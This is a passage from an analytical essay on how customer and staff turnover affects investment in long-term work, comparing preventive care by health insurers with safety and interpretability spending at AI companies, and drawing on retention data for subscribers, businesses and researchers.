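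The table gives Li's results for Salt Lake County, first with both insurers and then with only one. Insurer B provides more preventive care per dollar spent than insurer A.

| | Both insurers | Only B | Only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive spending per member | $106 | $342 | $306 |
| Average premium | $6,661 | $6,464 | $8,427 |
| Share of consumers with insurance | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| Yearly medical costs per consumer | $6,255 | $5,849 | $6,088 |
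| Change in consumers' overall gain, per person | – | +$48 | −$70 |

Preventive spending roughly triples when there is only one insurer in the market. Li attributes 84% of the increase to the insurer keeping more of the savings and 16% to the end of free riding. But a single insurer can also charge more relative to its costs, so fewer people buy insurance, and those without it receive little preventive care. Consumers are slightly better off if insurer B survives and slightly worse off if insurer A does, so competition harms consumers by weakening prevention about as much as it helps them by holding down prices.

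Even a single insurer loses members to employers' plans and to Medicare. A government insurer that covered people for life would not have this problem, but it might still underinvest in prevention. The economist Craig Garthwaite points out in Kellogg Insight's *The Misadventures of Insuring America* that politicians have a poor record of investing for the future.

### Keeping customers longer or setting a minimum

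Reducing turnover among customers could raise average medical costs. One way to reduce it is automatic re-enrolment, which puts members back in last year's plan unless they choose another. Li estimates that customers already dislike changing insurer as much as losing $460, and simulates what would happen if more of them stayed with their insurer. Insurers would keep more of the savings from prevention and spend more on it. But they would also raise their premiums, because fewer customers would leave in response. Some people would then drop their insurance and miss out on preventive care. The harm to them would outweigh the benefit to those who stayed insured, so average costs would rise.

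Li finds the same problem when fewer people move between the exchange and other kinds of insurance. New arrivals have no existing insurer to stick with, so they compare prices more freely than other customers. With fewer of them, insurers have less reason to keep premiums low. Reducing the yearly flow in and out of the exchange by 20 percentage points would leave consumers $167 worse off per person and raise average medical costs by $395.

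A minimum level of preventive spending works better. In the earlier example, an insurer that runs the diabetes programme alone spends $400 per patient and saves itself $162. If every insurer runs it, each loses some treated patients to rivals but gains others from them. As long as these flows balance and few people leave the market, each insurer saves about $750 for every $400 it spends. All insurers would gain if they all invested, but each does better by leaving the spending to the others.

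In Li's simulations, a spending minimum of up to $190 per member lowers medical costs and premiums and raises insurers' profits. Above $190, insurers earn less than they would with no minimum, but consumers still benefit. Consumers gain most at a minimum of $500 per member, which cuts average medical costs by $1,047 and leaves each consumer $208 better off. Above $500, consumers' gains shrink because the extra spending raises premiums too much.

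The $106 that the two insurers spent was underinvestment by two of the benchmarks. It was too little to maximize their joint profit, and far too little for their customers. Yet each insurer was spending the amount that was best for itself, given what the other was doing.

*An Insurance Structure to Encourage Investment in Preventative Health Care* proposes another solution, in which later insurers compensate earlier ones when an expected disease does not appear. This would make the fifth premise of the argument from turnover, that newcomers do not repay the people who left, false. But somebody would have to estimate how much the disease would have cost.

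All of Li's simulations depend on prevention saving money. If the savings were less than 65% of Li's estimate, a single insurer would no longer leave consumers better off. Some preventive care is worthwhile even though it doesn't reduce medical bills. *The Importance of Preventive Medical Care for Managing Chronic Disease* (Boone, Celhay and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 300,000 patients in Chile with diabetes and high blood pressure. More preventive visits led to earlier treatment of heart and circulatory problems and fewer deaths in hospital, but also to more hospital admissions. Li's model also assumes that savings begin the year after the care, which is more realistic for diabetes than for cancer screening, so the model is a better guide to investments that pay off within a few years than to those that take a decade.

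### Members who come back

Many people who leave an insurer later return to it. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022) followed about three million members of Anthem, a large national insurer. Each year 21.5% of members left. Within five years, 34% of leavers who had bought their own insurance had returned, as had 32% of those insured through an employer. Within ten years, 47% of each group had returned.

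At that rate of leaving, only about 9% of members would stay for ten years without a break. If everyone who came back stayed, the return rates imply that about 40% of the original members would be with Anthem in the tenth year. The true figure is probably lower, since some people who return will leave again. But even half as many returning members would make a large difference to an investment that takes ten years to pay off. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that so many former members coming back could encourage insurers to offer preventive services earlier.

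A small insurer may be less likely than one of Anthem's size to get former members back. Fang, Frean and colleagues think their findings may still apply to smaller insurers, because more than 80% of returning members came back in the same state and to the same type of insurance. Even when a member returns, the insurer misses the savings from the years the member was away.

The return rates are consistent with Li's results. People could already return to their old insurers in the markets Li studied, and insurers there still appear to have cut preventive spending when turnover rose. Returning members make prevention more profitable than yearly turnover suggests, but insurers may not account for this, or the effect may be too small to make up for the members who never return.

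### Patients and AI models

When a customer leaves, an AI company keeps the safer model it paid for, whereas an insurer loses the benefit of a screening when the member leaves. The AI company could lose half its customers every year and still recover the cost, as long as others replaced them. We therefore can't use Li's estimate of $5.31 per member to predict how much an AI company would cut its spending on a safer model if more of its customers left.

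Some safety work does resemble preventive care, in that one company pays for it and a rival may benefit if the customer leaves. Suppose an AI company trains a hospital's staff to spot errors in medical notes written by its model. If the hospital switches to a competitor, the staff will keep those skills, and the competitor's product will cause fewer accidents. A rival could also benefit if an AI company finds and repairs security flaws in a bank's software, or helps people learn not to depend too heavily on chatbots.

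Even then, a hospital may itself be willing to pay for the training, because it knows that it will keep its staff's skills. Patients in Utah, by contrast, placed almost no value on preventive care, so their insurers had to pay for it out of future savings. Turnover is a greater threat to this kind of work when the customers are individuals who don't notice the benefit.

Some of the benefit may also disappear when a customer leaves. Cebul and colleagues give the example of an insurer that spends time and money learning about a new client's medical needs, work the next insurer has to repeat. An AI company might similarly spend months adjusting its safeguards to a law firm's confidential documents. If the firm switches, the company has little use for those adjustments and the competitor has to start again. The value of the investment therefore depends on keeping the customer, even though no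 competitor benefits from it.

The interpretability programme's results are just as useful to the company after a customer leaves, which makes the programme different from both the screening and the adjusted safeguards. Locking customers in would do little to encourage this research, but it could still raise prices, as it did in Li's simulations. A researcher who changes jobs is the closest match to the departing patient. Li draws a similar parallel with job training, which employers are more likely to provide when workers stay longer.

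An AI company can also lose the benefit of its safety work by replacing the model. A repair that works on only one model is useless once the company retires that model, even if every customer stays. Interpretability tools designed for today's models may fail on those released in three years. For this kind of work, the share of methods that still work on the next model matters more than the customer renewal rate.

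## Users who switch AI providers

Paying users of AI services leave even faster than members of American health insurers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied anonymised card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The data cover 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. After a year, 20% to 45% of customers were still paying, depending on the provider. In the insurance market that Li studied, a single insurer kept 53%.

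In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers in the data paid at least one of the four companies. OpenAI had 2.4% of consumers as customers and Anthropic had 0.5%, and nearly all of these customers had plans costing $30 a month or less. The figures leave out people who use free versions and employees whose company pays. The main analysis in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) also leaves out any month in which a consumer made fewer than 20 card transactions, which reduces the sample to 82 million people.

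### How many subscribers remain after three years

News reports of the study give separate figures for each provider. The first four columns of the table come from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026), except xAI's one-year figure, which comes from IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). The last two columns are rough projections from those numbers.

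| Provider | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years, at a constant yearly rate | 3 years, allowing for early leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 9% | 20% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 4% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 3% | 9% |

Google kept the fewest customers. Kitson puts its one-year figure at just over 20% and IT之家 at 25%.

Suppose an OpenAI subscriber were deciding whether to pay for the three-year interpretability programme, and would benefit only if they stayed subscribed. With 45% annual retention and a 10% discount rate, the benefit would have to be about 15 times the cost. At 20% retention, the lowest rate in the study, it would have to be 166 times.

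These multiples are too high, because most people who leave do so early. OpenAI loses 23% of new subscribers in the first month, but only 18% of those who stay six months leave in the next six. If that slower pace continued, 20% of the original group would remain after three years, and its required multiple would fall from 15 to 6.6. Anthropic's would fall from 49 to 14.

Another source gives a similar rate for established subscribers. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who weren't also paying for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT. If they kept leaving at that rate, 27% would remain after three years, and the multiple would be 4.9. Among those paying for both, 72.5% kept ChatGPT, which implies a multiple of 9.2. YipitData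 warns that it may have missed some cancellations, so true retention rates could be lower.

The card data, by contrast, probably overstate how many customers leave. Faisal (2026) points out in *Harvard Study* that they may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so a customer who starts paying that way would look like one who had left. Other companies' data show less turnover. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* reports that 89% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after one quarter, compared with 65% in the study by Egan and colleagues. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank also found little turnover among its customers.

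Even so, AI subscriptions don't seem to last as long as most others. Faisal reports that Netflix and Spotify each kept about 70% of their customers for a year in the same card data. Some of those customers may have stayed because they forgot to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examined ten subscription services and found that customers were much more likely to cancel in months when their payment card was replaced and they had to renew actively. Forgetful subscribers make a company's revenue steadier without giving it more reason to earn their trust.

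### Users who keep several services

Many people who leave one AI service were already using another. Economists call using several competing providers at once *multihoming*. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two AI models in the past six months and 52.9% had used at least three. These respondents were unusually keen users, and about four fifths of all respondents used AI chat every day.

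Many developers also use more than one AI provider. OpenRouter lets customers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that 70% of OpenRouter's users have used at least two providers and that the average account has used more than five models.

Egan and colleagues find that paying for several services is also common, but that it has declined as each provider's models have become able to do more. Someone who once paid for one model to write and another to program may now need only one. The cancelled service loses revenue, but the user may keep a free account and return when a better model comes out, so retention rates for paid subscriptions make users' horizons look shorter than they are.

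OpenRouter's records also suggest that a few early groups of users keep using a model far longer than people who start later. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from a16z, the venture capital firm whose staff co-wrote the study, suggests that the early users had found a model that suited a particular need, while later users were ready to move to the next new model.

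This analysis counts people as retained if they come back in any later month, even after a gap, which makes loyalty look higher than in the card data. But it tracks individual models rather than companies, so a developer who moves from one version of Claude to the next counts as having left, even though they still use Anthropic's models and would benefit from any safety research that carried over.

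### Charging users for later safety

Turnover among users could reduce long-payoff safety work by making users unwilling to pay for it, making a good reputation worth less, or making revenue too uncertain to support long projects.

Users appear very unwilling to pay more. Kitson reports an estimate by Egan and colleagues that a 10% price rise reduces demand by 46%. OpenAI has about five million American subscribers, going by Faisal's estimate that 2.9% of consumers is roughly six million people. If it tried to recover the $60 million cost of the interpretability programme from them over three years, each would have to pay an extra 33 cents a month, a 1.7% rise on a $20 plan. If the 46% estimate holds for small changes, that would drive away nearly 8% of subscribers and reduce revenue by more than $70 million a year, although the company would also have fewer people to serve.

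A company that already charges the most profitable price can't simply pass the cost of research on to users. It has to pay out of its profits or its investors' money, and the burden on current users is mainly a slower or less convenient service.

Turnover is only one possible reason for this price sensitivity. Egan and colleagues find that people care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it. Someone who planned to use AI for the next twenty years might still refuse to pay one provider an extra dollar if a rival offered much the same service.

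If all providers had to do the same safety work, customers would have less reason to leave any one of them over the cost. Such a requirement could therefore help AI companies much as a minimum level of preventive spending helped the insurers in Li's simulations.

### Reputation and repeat purchases

A company may still invest in safety to protect its reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how repeat purchases can give a seller a reason to provide good quality even when no court would enforce a promise to do so. Buyers can't judge the product until they have bought it. A seller who lowers quality saves money once but loses future sales. Providing good quality is more profitable if those sales earn enough, so the price must be higher than the cost of making a good product.

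Competitors would normally undercut such a price, but in Klein and Leffler's theory, buyers distrust a very low price because a seller who earns nothing on future sales has nothing to lose by cheating. Sellers instead compete by spending on things like a brand name or an expensive shopfront, which would lose their value if customers stopped coming.

AI users are sensitive to price, which suggests that the profit on each customer is fairly small. By one estimate, a 10% price rise would leave a company with 46% fewer customers. Under a standard pricing rule for a company with one product, that implies a margin of about 22% of the price, or a little over $4 a month on a $20 plan (about $50 a year).

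At a discount rate of 10%, the company's profit from a current customer in later years would be worth about $35 today with 45% retention and $225 with 90% retention. If the company could save $100 per customer by skipping safety tests, and would lose only its current customers when they found out, it would skip the tests at 45% retention but not at 90%.

However, this calculation assumes that new customers never hear what happened to the old ones. If they do hear, the company also loses the people who would have replaced those who left. If its number of customers would otherwise stay constant, the future profit from each customer's place is worth $500, however often the person filling it changes. Klein and Leffler assume that news of poor quality reaches all buyers.

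Turnover therefore weakens a reputation mainly when the users who leave don't share what they know. A faulty answer that one user notices and never mentions may not matter much to the company, but a widely reported accident will. Small margins reduce the value of a reputation whether or not the information spreads. Egan and colleagues expect margins to stay under pressure unless one provider's models become much better than its rivals'.

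### Uncertain revenue

Customer turnover puts a long research project at risk when the company can't predict how many new customers it will find. If the company can reliably replace the customers it loses, turnover doesn't make its revenue uncertain.

New models cause customers to move suddenly between providers. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's exclusive customers who start paying it rises by about a quarter that month, and by 23% the month after, according to Kitson. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February 2026, and the number of people paying it tripled between January and April. A rival that expected to lose customers after such a release might cut a three-year project before anything that could improve its next model.

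*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, finds that every major release it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, with little sign that providers were gaining users at one another's expense. After an OpenAI release, for example, the number of Claude users grew. The two findings are compatible, because rapid growth can more than make up for the customers a company loses to a rival. Switching would threaten revenue more if the market stopped growing.

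The effect also depends on who a company's customers are. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's. Most of the rest of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Switching providers is more work for them than for consumers because they may have to retrain employees, check the new service's security and rebuild their own software around it.

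There is no equally detailed evidence on how long businesses stay with an AI provider. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares the consumer figures with a median *gross revenue retention* of 91% for companies that sell software to businesses. This is the share of last year's revenue from existing customers that remains after cancellations and spending cuts, so losing one large customer can matter more than losing fifty small ones.

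Software companies often report a more flattering measure, *net revenue retention*, which also includes increases in existing customers' spending. Suppose ten law firms each pay an AI company $100,000 a year. Four of them leave, and the other six double their spending. The AI company's customer retention and gross revenue retention are both 60%, but its net revenue retention is 120% because the remaining six firms now pay a total of $1.2 million a year.

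Net revenue retention is a useful guide to whether a company can afford a long project, but not to how many customers will remain when the project finishes. Businesses are using AI for more of their work, so an AI company's remaining customers could increase their spending enough to keep its net revenue retention well above 100% even while many others leave.

Businesses also use several providers at once. Awan and colleagues cite a survey of 150 technical leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which found in mid-2025 that most of their organisations used more than one model. A business could move most of its work to a rival without closing its account. The original provider would still count it as a customer, but would lose most of the revenue.

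### Leaving over safety or ethics

Easy switching also has a safety advantage, because users can quickly punish a company whose product harms them. Users who are locked into a service may complain but keep paying, while those who use two or three services can compare answers and move their work to the more reliable one. If retention is low because users quickly leave unsafe products, the company has more reason to invest in safety.

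The clearest recent case of users switching concerns ethics more than product safety. In February 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense, and ChatGPT uninstalls jumped measurably. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes the episode and reports that Claude reached first place in the American App Store that month.

It is hard to tell how much money OpenAI lost as a result, because many of the people who uninstalled the app may never have paid for it. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% were paying only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. This fits with some users leaving OpenAI in protest, but receipts don't show why people cancelled. Some may have preferred Claude 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the agreement.

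The agreement was also unusually easy to react to, because it was public, it happened on a known date and anyone who disliked it could delete the app that day. A decision to cancel a three-year research programme might never become public, and users would have no bad experience to alert them to it.

### What users notice

Users mostly respond to faults they see for themselves. When Awan and colleagues asked users about the most frustrating limits of AI models, the two most persistent complaints in 329 written answers were hallucination (models making things up) and content moderation. Fear of losing customers therefore encourages companies to make their models more accurate. But it may also encourage them to relax their filters, since some users in the survey chose Grok for its content policy.

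A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon mainly protects people other than the user, but the user goes without an answer when it blocks a harmless question by mistake. When users leave over such mistakes, the company loses business because of its safety work, and it loses more when switching is easy.

Rare faults are harder for users to punish. If someone sends a model 1,000 requests a year, a mistake that occurs once in every 100 requests will affect them about ten times a year. A dangerous fault that occurs once in every ten million requests will affect them, on average, once in 10,000 years. Almost no user could learn from experience which of two companies had the lower rate of such faults.

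If the company had 100 million users like this one, the same fault would occur about 10,000 times a year. The company could find these cases in its records, and journalists or researchers could collect enough of them to warn other users. Published incident reports can therefore give users a reason to switch over harms that most of them will never experience. But each user's own risk may still be so small that they care more about a lower price or a better model.

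Distant harms don't provide even this much evidence. If a company neglects research that it will need to control a much more capable model in 2031, there may be no incidents to count in 2027, and users who cancel their subscriptions after a disaster are too late to prevent it. The threat of losing customers is therefore a much stronger incentive for safety work like the content filter than for the interpretability programme.

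### Businesses that build on someone else's model

A business that uses an AI model to serve its customers has more reason than an individual user to care about rare faults, since it sees many more conversations and may have to pay for the accidents. Tsoy models this situation with an AI company that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty. The supplier loses nothing directly, so it gains from making its model safer only if the agencies pay more for it.

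The supplier may invest too little in safety partly because it is paid afterwards. In Tsoy's model, it first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. By then it has already spent the money, so it can't threaten to withhold the work unless the agencies cover the cost. The fee depends on how much each agency gains from using the AI model and on the supplier's bargaining power.

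Suppose safety training would cost the supplier $7 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the supplier could collect half of these savings in fees, it would receive $5 million and would not do the training, although the agencies would save $10 million. If it could collect 80%, it would receive $8 million and go ahead. (This example ignores competition between the agencies, which Tsoy's model includes.)

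Competition gives each agency a strong reason to do its own safety training. Tsoy's equations imply that when ten businesses sell moderately similar products, a cost saving raises a business's sales four times as much if only that business gets it as it would if all ten did.

Tsoy's model has only one round. In reality, the supplier and the agencies might solve the payment problem by agreeing to share the cost before the work begins. An agency that expected to use the same supplier for ten years would have good reason to sign, but one that might switch next spring would prefer to wait and see which AI model is safest. Turnover among business customers could therefore worsen the payment problem, which exists even without turnover.

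Tsoy treats safety work as collecting more training examples, with accidents becoming steadily less common as the number of examples grows. This reasonably describes teaching a chatbot not to give unqualified advice, but it doesn't fit catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out, or research that may produce nothing for three years.

In the model, which is limited to ordinary errors, regulators could increase investment by setting a minimum level of safety, either for the supplier or for the businesses that use its AI. But a strict minimum would also reduce their profits, and might slow AI adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

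## Employees who leave AI companies

A safety researcher who resigns may take away skills that an AI company spent years paying for, while a user who cancels a subscription costs it a few dollars of profit a month. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker explained why the effect of turnover on training depends on the type of skill. *General* skills, such as statistics, are useful to many employers, while *firm-specific* skills, such as knowing the quirks of one company's software, are useful only to the current one.

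### Who pays for training

Suppose a course in interpretability costs $100,000 and makes a researcher $100,000 a year more productive for three years. If the skill is general and employers compete freely for staff, the researcher's employer will have to raise their pay by $100,000 a year to match rivals' offers. The employer gains nothing from the course, so it won't pay for it. In Becker's theory, researchers pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn, and they keep the benefit wherever they work, so turnover doesn't harm training.

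No rival will pay extra for a firm-specific skill. Becker expected the employer and employee to share the cost and the gain of training in such skills, which gives each a reason to stay with the other. Turnover discourages this training because the skill becomes worthless to everyone when the researcher leaves. A company whose staff leave often may therefore be right to spend less on it, even from society's point of view.

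In practice, many companies pay for general training too. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). An employer knows how good its own staff are, while rivals worry that job seekers are the weaker ones. Rivals therefore offer less than a good worker is worth, which lets the current employer keep part of the gain from training.

If rivals would offer the researcher only $50,000 more, the company keeps the other $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years. At 90% annual retention it can expect about $122,000, which still covers the cost of the course, but at 80% it can expect only about $98,000, which doesn't. The course is worth $300,000 to society in either case, because the researcher would use the skill for all three years at one employer or another. At 80% retention, turnover alone therefore prevents worthwhile training unless the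 researcher pays part of the cost.

Acemoglu and Pischke also found that an industry can settle into one of two patterns. In one, few people quit, rivals are suspicious of those who do, and employers keep enough of the gain from training to train generously. In the other, many people quit for ordinary reasons, so rivals pay job changers well and employers train little. AI research looks more like the second pattern, since rivals can judge researchers by reading their papers.

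### When a rival hires the researcher

Some employers try to prevent poaching with non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. In *Consider This* (2019), Evan Starr compared American states to see whether the law mattered more in occupations that often use these clauses. Average enforcement was associated with about 14% more training and 4% lower hourly wages than no enforcement. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses.

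Poaching may harm society much less than it harms the company that trained the employee. If a rival hires an interpretability researcher to do the same work, the first company loses what it invested in training, but society still benefits from the researcher's skills. Society may even gain if the new employer had weaker safety research. Society loses if the researcher switches to making models more capable, if the old project collapses, or if the first company trains fewer people afterward.

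Many people who leave one leading AI company go to another. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks careers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) described an earlier analysis, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Neither analysis shows how many of these people worked on safety, or whether they still do.

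Poaching can also discourage companies from sharing what they learn. Nolan says DeepMind tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who want to publish. The rules may therefore encourage researchers to leave and take their knowledge with them.

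### How long staff stay

Staff at AI companies stay much longer than paying users do. The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. The first column of figures below is from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, which reports SignalFire's results for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The other columns are calculated from it, and the last uses a 10% discount rate.

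| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly retention | Still there after three years, at that rate | Required multiple for a three-year benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 89% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 88% | 69% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 82% | 55% | 2.4 |
| Meta | 64% | 80% | 51% | 2.6 |

An OpenAI employee needs a benefit of only 2.4 times the cost, compared with about 15 times for a subscriber at a constant retention rate. The employee needs less if they would keep some of the benefit after leaving. Attrition at OpenAI and Anthropic is not unusual for technology companies. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%, while the implied rates for all staff are 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI.

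However, SignalFire's figures for AI companies predate the summer of 2025, when Meta began a recruitment drive with very large pay offers. The last people in the sample reached two years at their companies early that year. The figures also cover all employees, and safety researchers may leave at a different rate.

Zeki has newer data, covering 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, but the published figures compare hires with departures. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

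Fast growth raises a company's ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are just as likely to leave. If two companies with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic's departures that year equaled about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI's about 21%. These figures are roughly consistent with SignalFire's retention rates.

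According to OODA Loop, SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, and OpenAI 2.18 times as fast. Combined with Zeki's growth rate, Anthropic's ratio would mean that it lost about 90% of its starting number in a year. That is hard to believe of a company that kept 80% of its recruits for two years. SignalFire and Zeki are probably counting different groups of people, so small differences between companies in either set of data mean little.

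### Choosing projects that finish in time

Even a moderate chance of leaving can influence which projects researchers choose. Suppose a researcher can spend three years either making six improvements to a content filter, one every six months, or completing one interpretability project. Each improvement earns recognition worth 1, and the interpretability project earns 7 at the end. A researcher who is certain to stay chooses interpretability. If the researcher has only an 80% chance of staying each year, the expected recognition is 3.6 for the interpretability project and 4.1 for the filter improvements, because most of the improvements come earlier, when the researcher is more likely to still be there.

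This assumes that researchers lose the recognition if they leave before the work is finished. If they can publish early results or continue the project elsewhere, the difference shrinks. Some people also stay in a job to finish a project, so long projects may themselves reduce turnover.

Some evidence suggests that longer horizons change the research people do. *Incentives and Creativity*, which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso published in 2011, compared American biologists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported scientists for five years at a time and tolerated early failures, while ordinary government grants were shorter and tied to particular projects. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers much more often than similarly accomplished colleagues, and were more likely to take up new topics. They also had more freedom, so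 the longer horizon may not explain the whole difference.

DeepMind's time horizon seems to have shortened before staff left. Some current and former staff told Nolan that work on Google's Gemini models had displaced the open-ended science that originally attracted researchers. They also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a project can lose researchers who stay at the company. The 2021 paper named 29 authors, and 13 have since left, which implies fairly good yearly retention of about 89%. But in the year before July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors, some of them to Gemini. A company could keep every member of an interpretability team and still end the team's research by moving them to a new product.

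### Managers who have moved on

Managers who cancel long projects may have left by the time the harm appears. Suppose a manager ends an interpretability programme, is promoted for saving money and has an 80% chance of staying at the company each year. If a dangerous fault comes to light five years later, the chance that the manager still works there is about one in three. A successor can reasonably say that someone else made the decision.

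American weapons programmes often change managers during development. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported on 39 major programmes that had started since March 2001. The programmes had been in development for an average of 37 months, but their managers had stayed for only about 17. The auditors said this turnover made it hard to hold managers accountable, but did not measure how much it contributed to delays or extra costs.

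Good records would help an AI company here too, but blaming someone who has left matters only if it affects their career, money or conscience. A manager who has joined another company may lose little unless the new employer hears about the mistake and cares.

### Knowledge that leaves with a team

Teams don't record everything they know. Their members may remember which experiments failed, which results nobody could repeat and whom to ask about a strange measurement. When those members leave, their successors have to work these things out for themselves, if they can.

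The United States ran into this when it refurbished a nuclear warhead that contained a secret material called Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency responsible had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. This cost $69 million and delayed the warheads. Scientists at Los Alamos later discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original workers had not known this, so better records alone would not have revealed it.

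It is hard to measure how much a departure harms the remaining team because people often leave teams that are already doing badly. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell avoided this problem in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) by studying American inventors whose co-inventors had died young. Eight years later, the survivors were earning about 4% less than comparable inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations, had fallen by 15%. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams. Unlike the inventors who died, AI researchers who resign can still answer former colleagues' questions, though a new employer may forbid it.

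Turnover can also make everyday work less safe. In a 2018 study of Californian nursing homes, Yaa Akosa Antwi and John Bowblis estimated the effect of nurse turnover by using the fact that fewer nurses quit when local unemployment is high. They estimated that a ten-point rise in turnover led to 2.2 more violations at each yearly inspection, an increase of about 19%. This supports the idea that losing experienced staff can cause harm, but nursing care is more like routine AI safety work, such as running a content filter, than research that takes several years to pay off.

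Employees sometimes leave AI companies in groups. Several staff left Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI startup, within days of each other in January 2026, and at least one researcher went to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Colleagues who move together to the same employer can take much of their shared knowledge with them, so the old company may lose much more than society does.

### The departures of 2026

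Several safety researchers have publicly left AI companies in 2026. A resignation may weaken a company's safety work by breaking up a team, or it may result from already weak safety work if the researcher has lost confidence in the company. It may also draw attention to the problem and lead the company to do more safety work.

In February, researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). They publicly warned of the risks, so their departures drew attention to safety. Whether the companies' safety work suffered depends on how easily the researchers could be replaced.

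Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted much more attention. Coxon announced it in a post that received over 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. But Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so no safety team lost a member. Coxon also didn't resign because of safety failures seen at Anthropic. Coxon told Mills that the company had not so far compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting.

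Two people who still worked on safety at Anthropic supported parts of the departing researcher's warning. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

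Employees who fear an AI disaster would benefit from preventing it wherever they worked, so turnover explains little about their motives. It may still affect the motives of colleagues who care mainly about their next promotion.

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

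These departures may have interrupted long-payoff safety work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems, which should matter more as the systems become more capable. But if Balesni's account is right, OpenAI's priorities cut the researchers' tenure short, rather than short tenure causing the company to neglect safety. The three also feared that the firings would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, which could weaken the safety work of those who stay.

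### The threat of leaving

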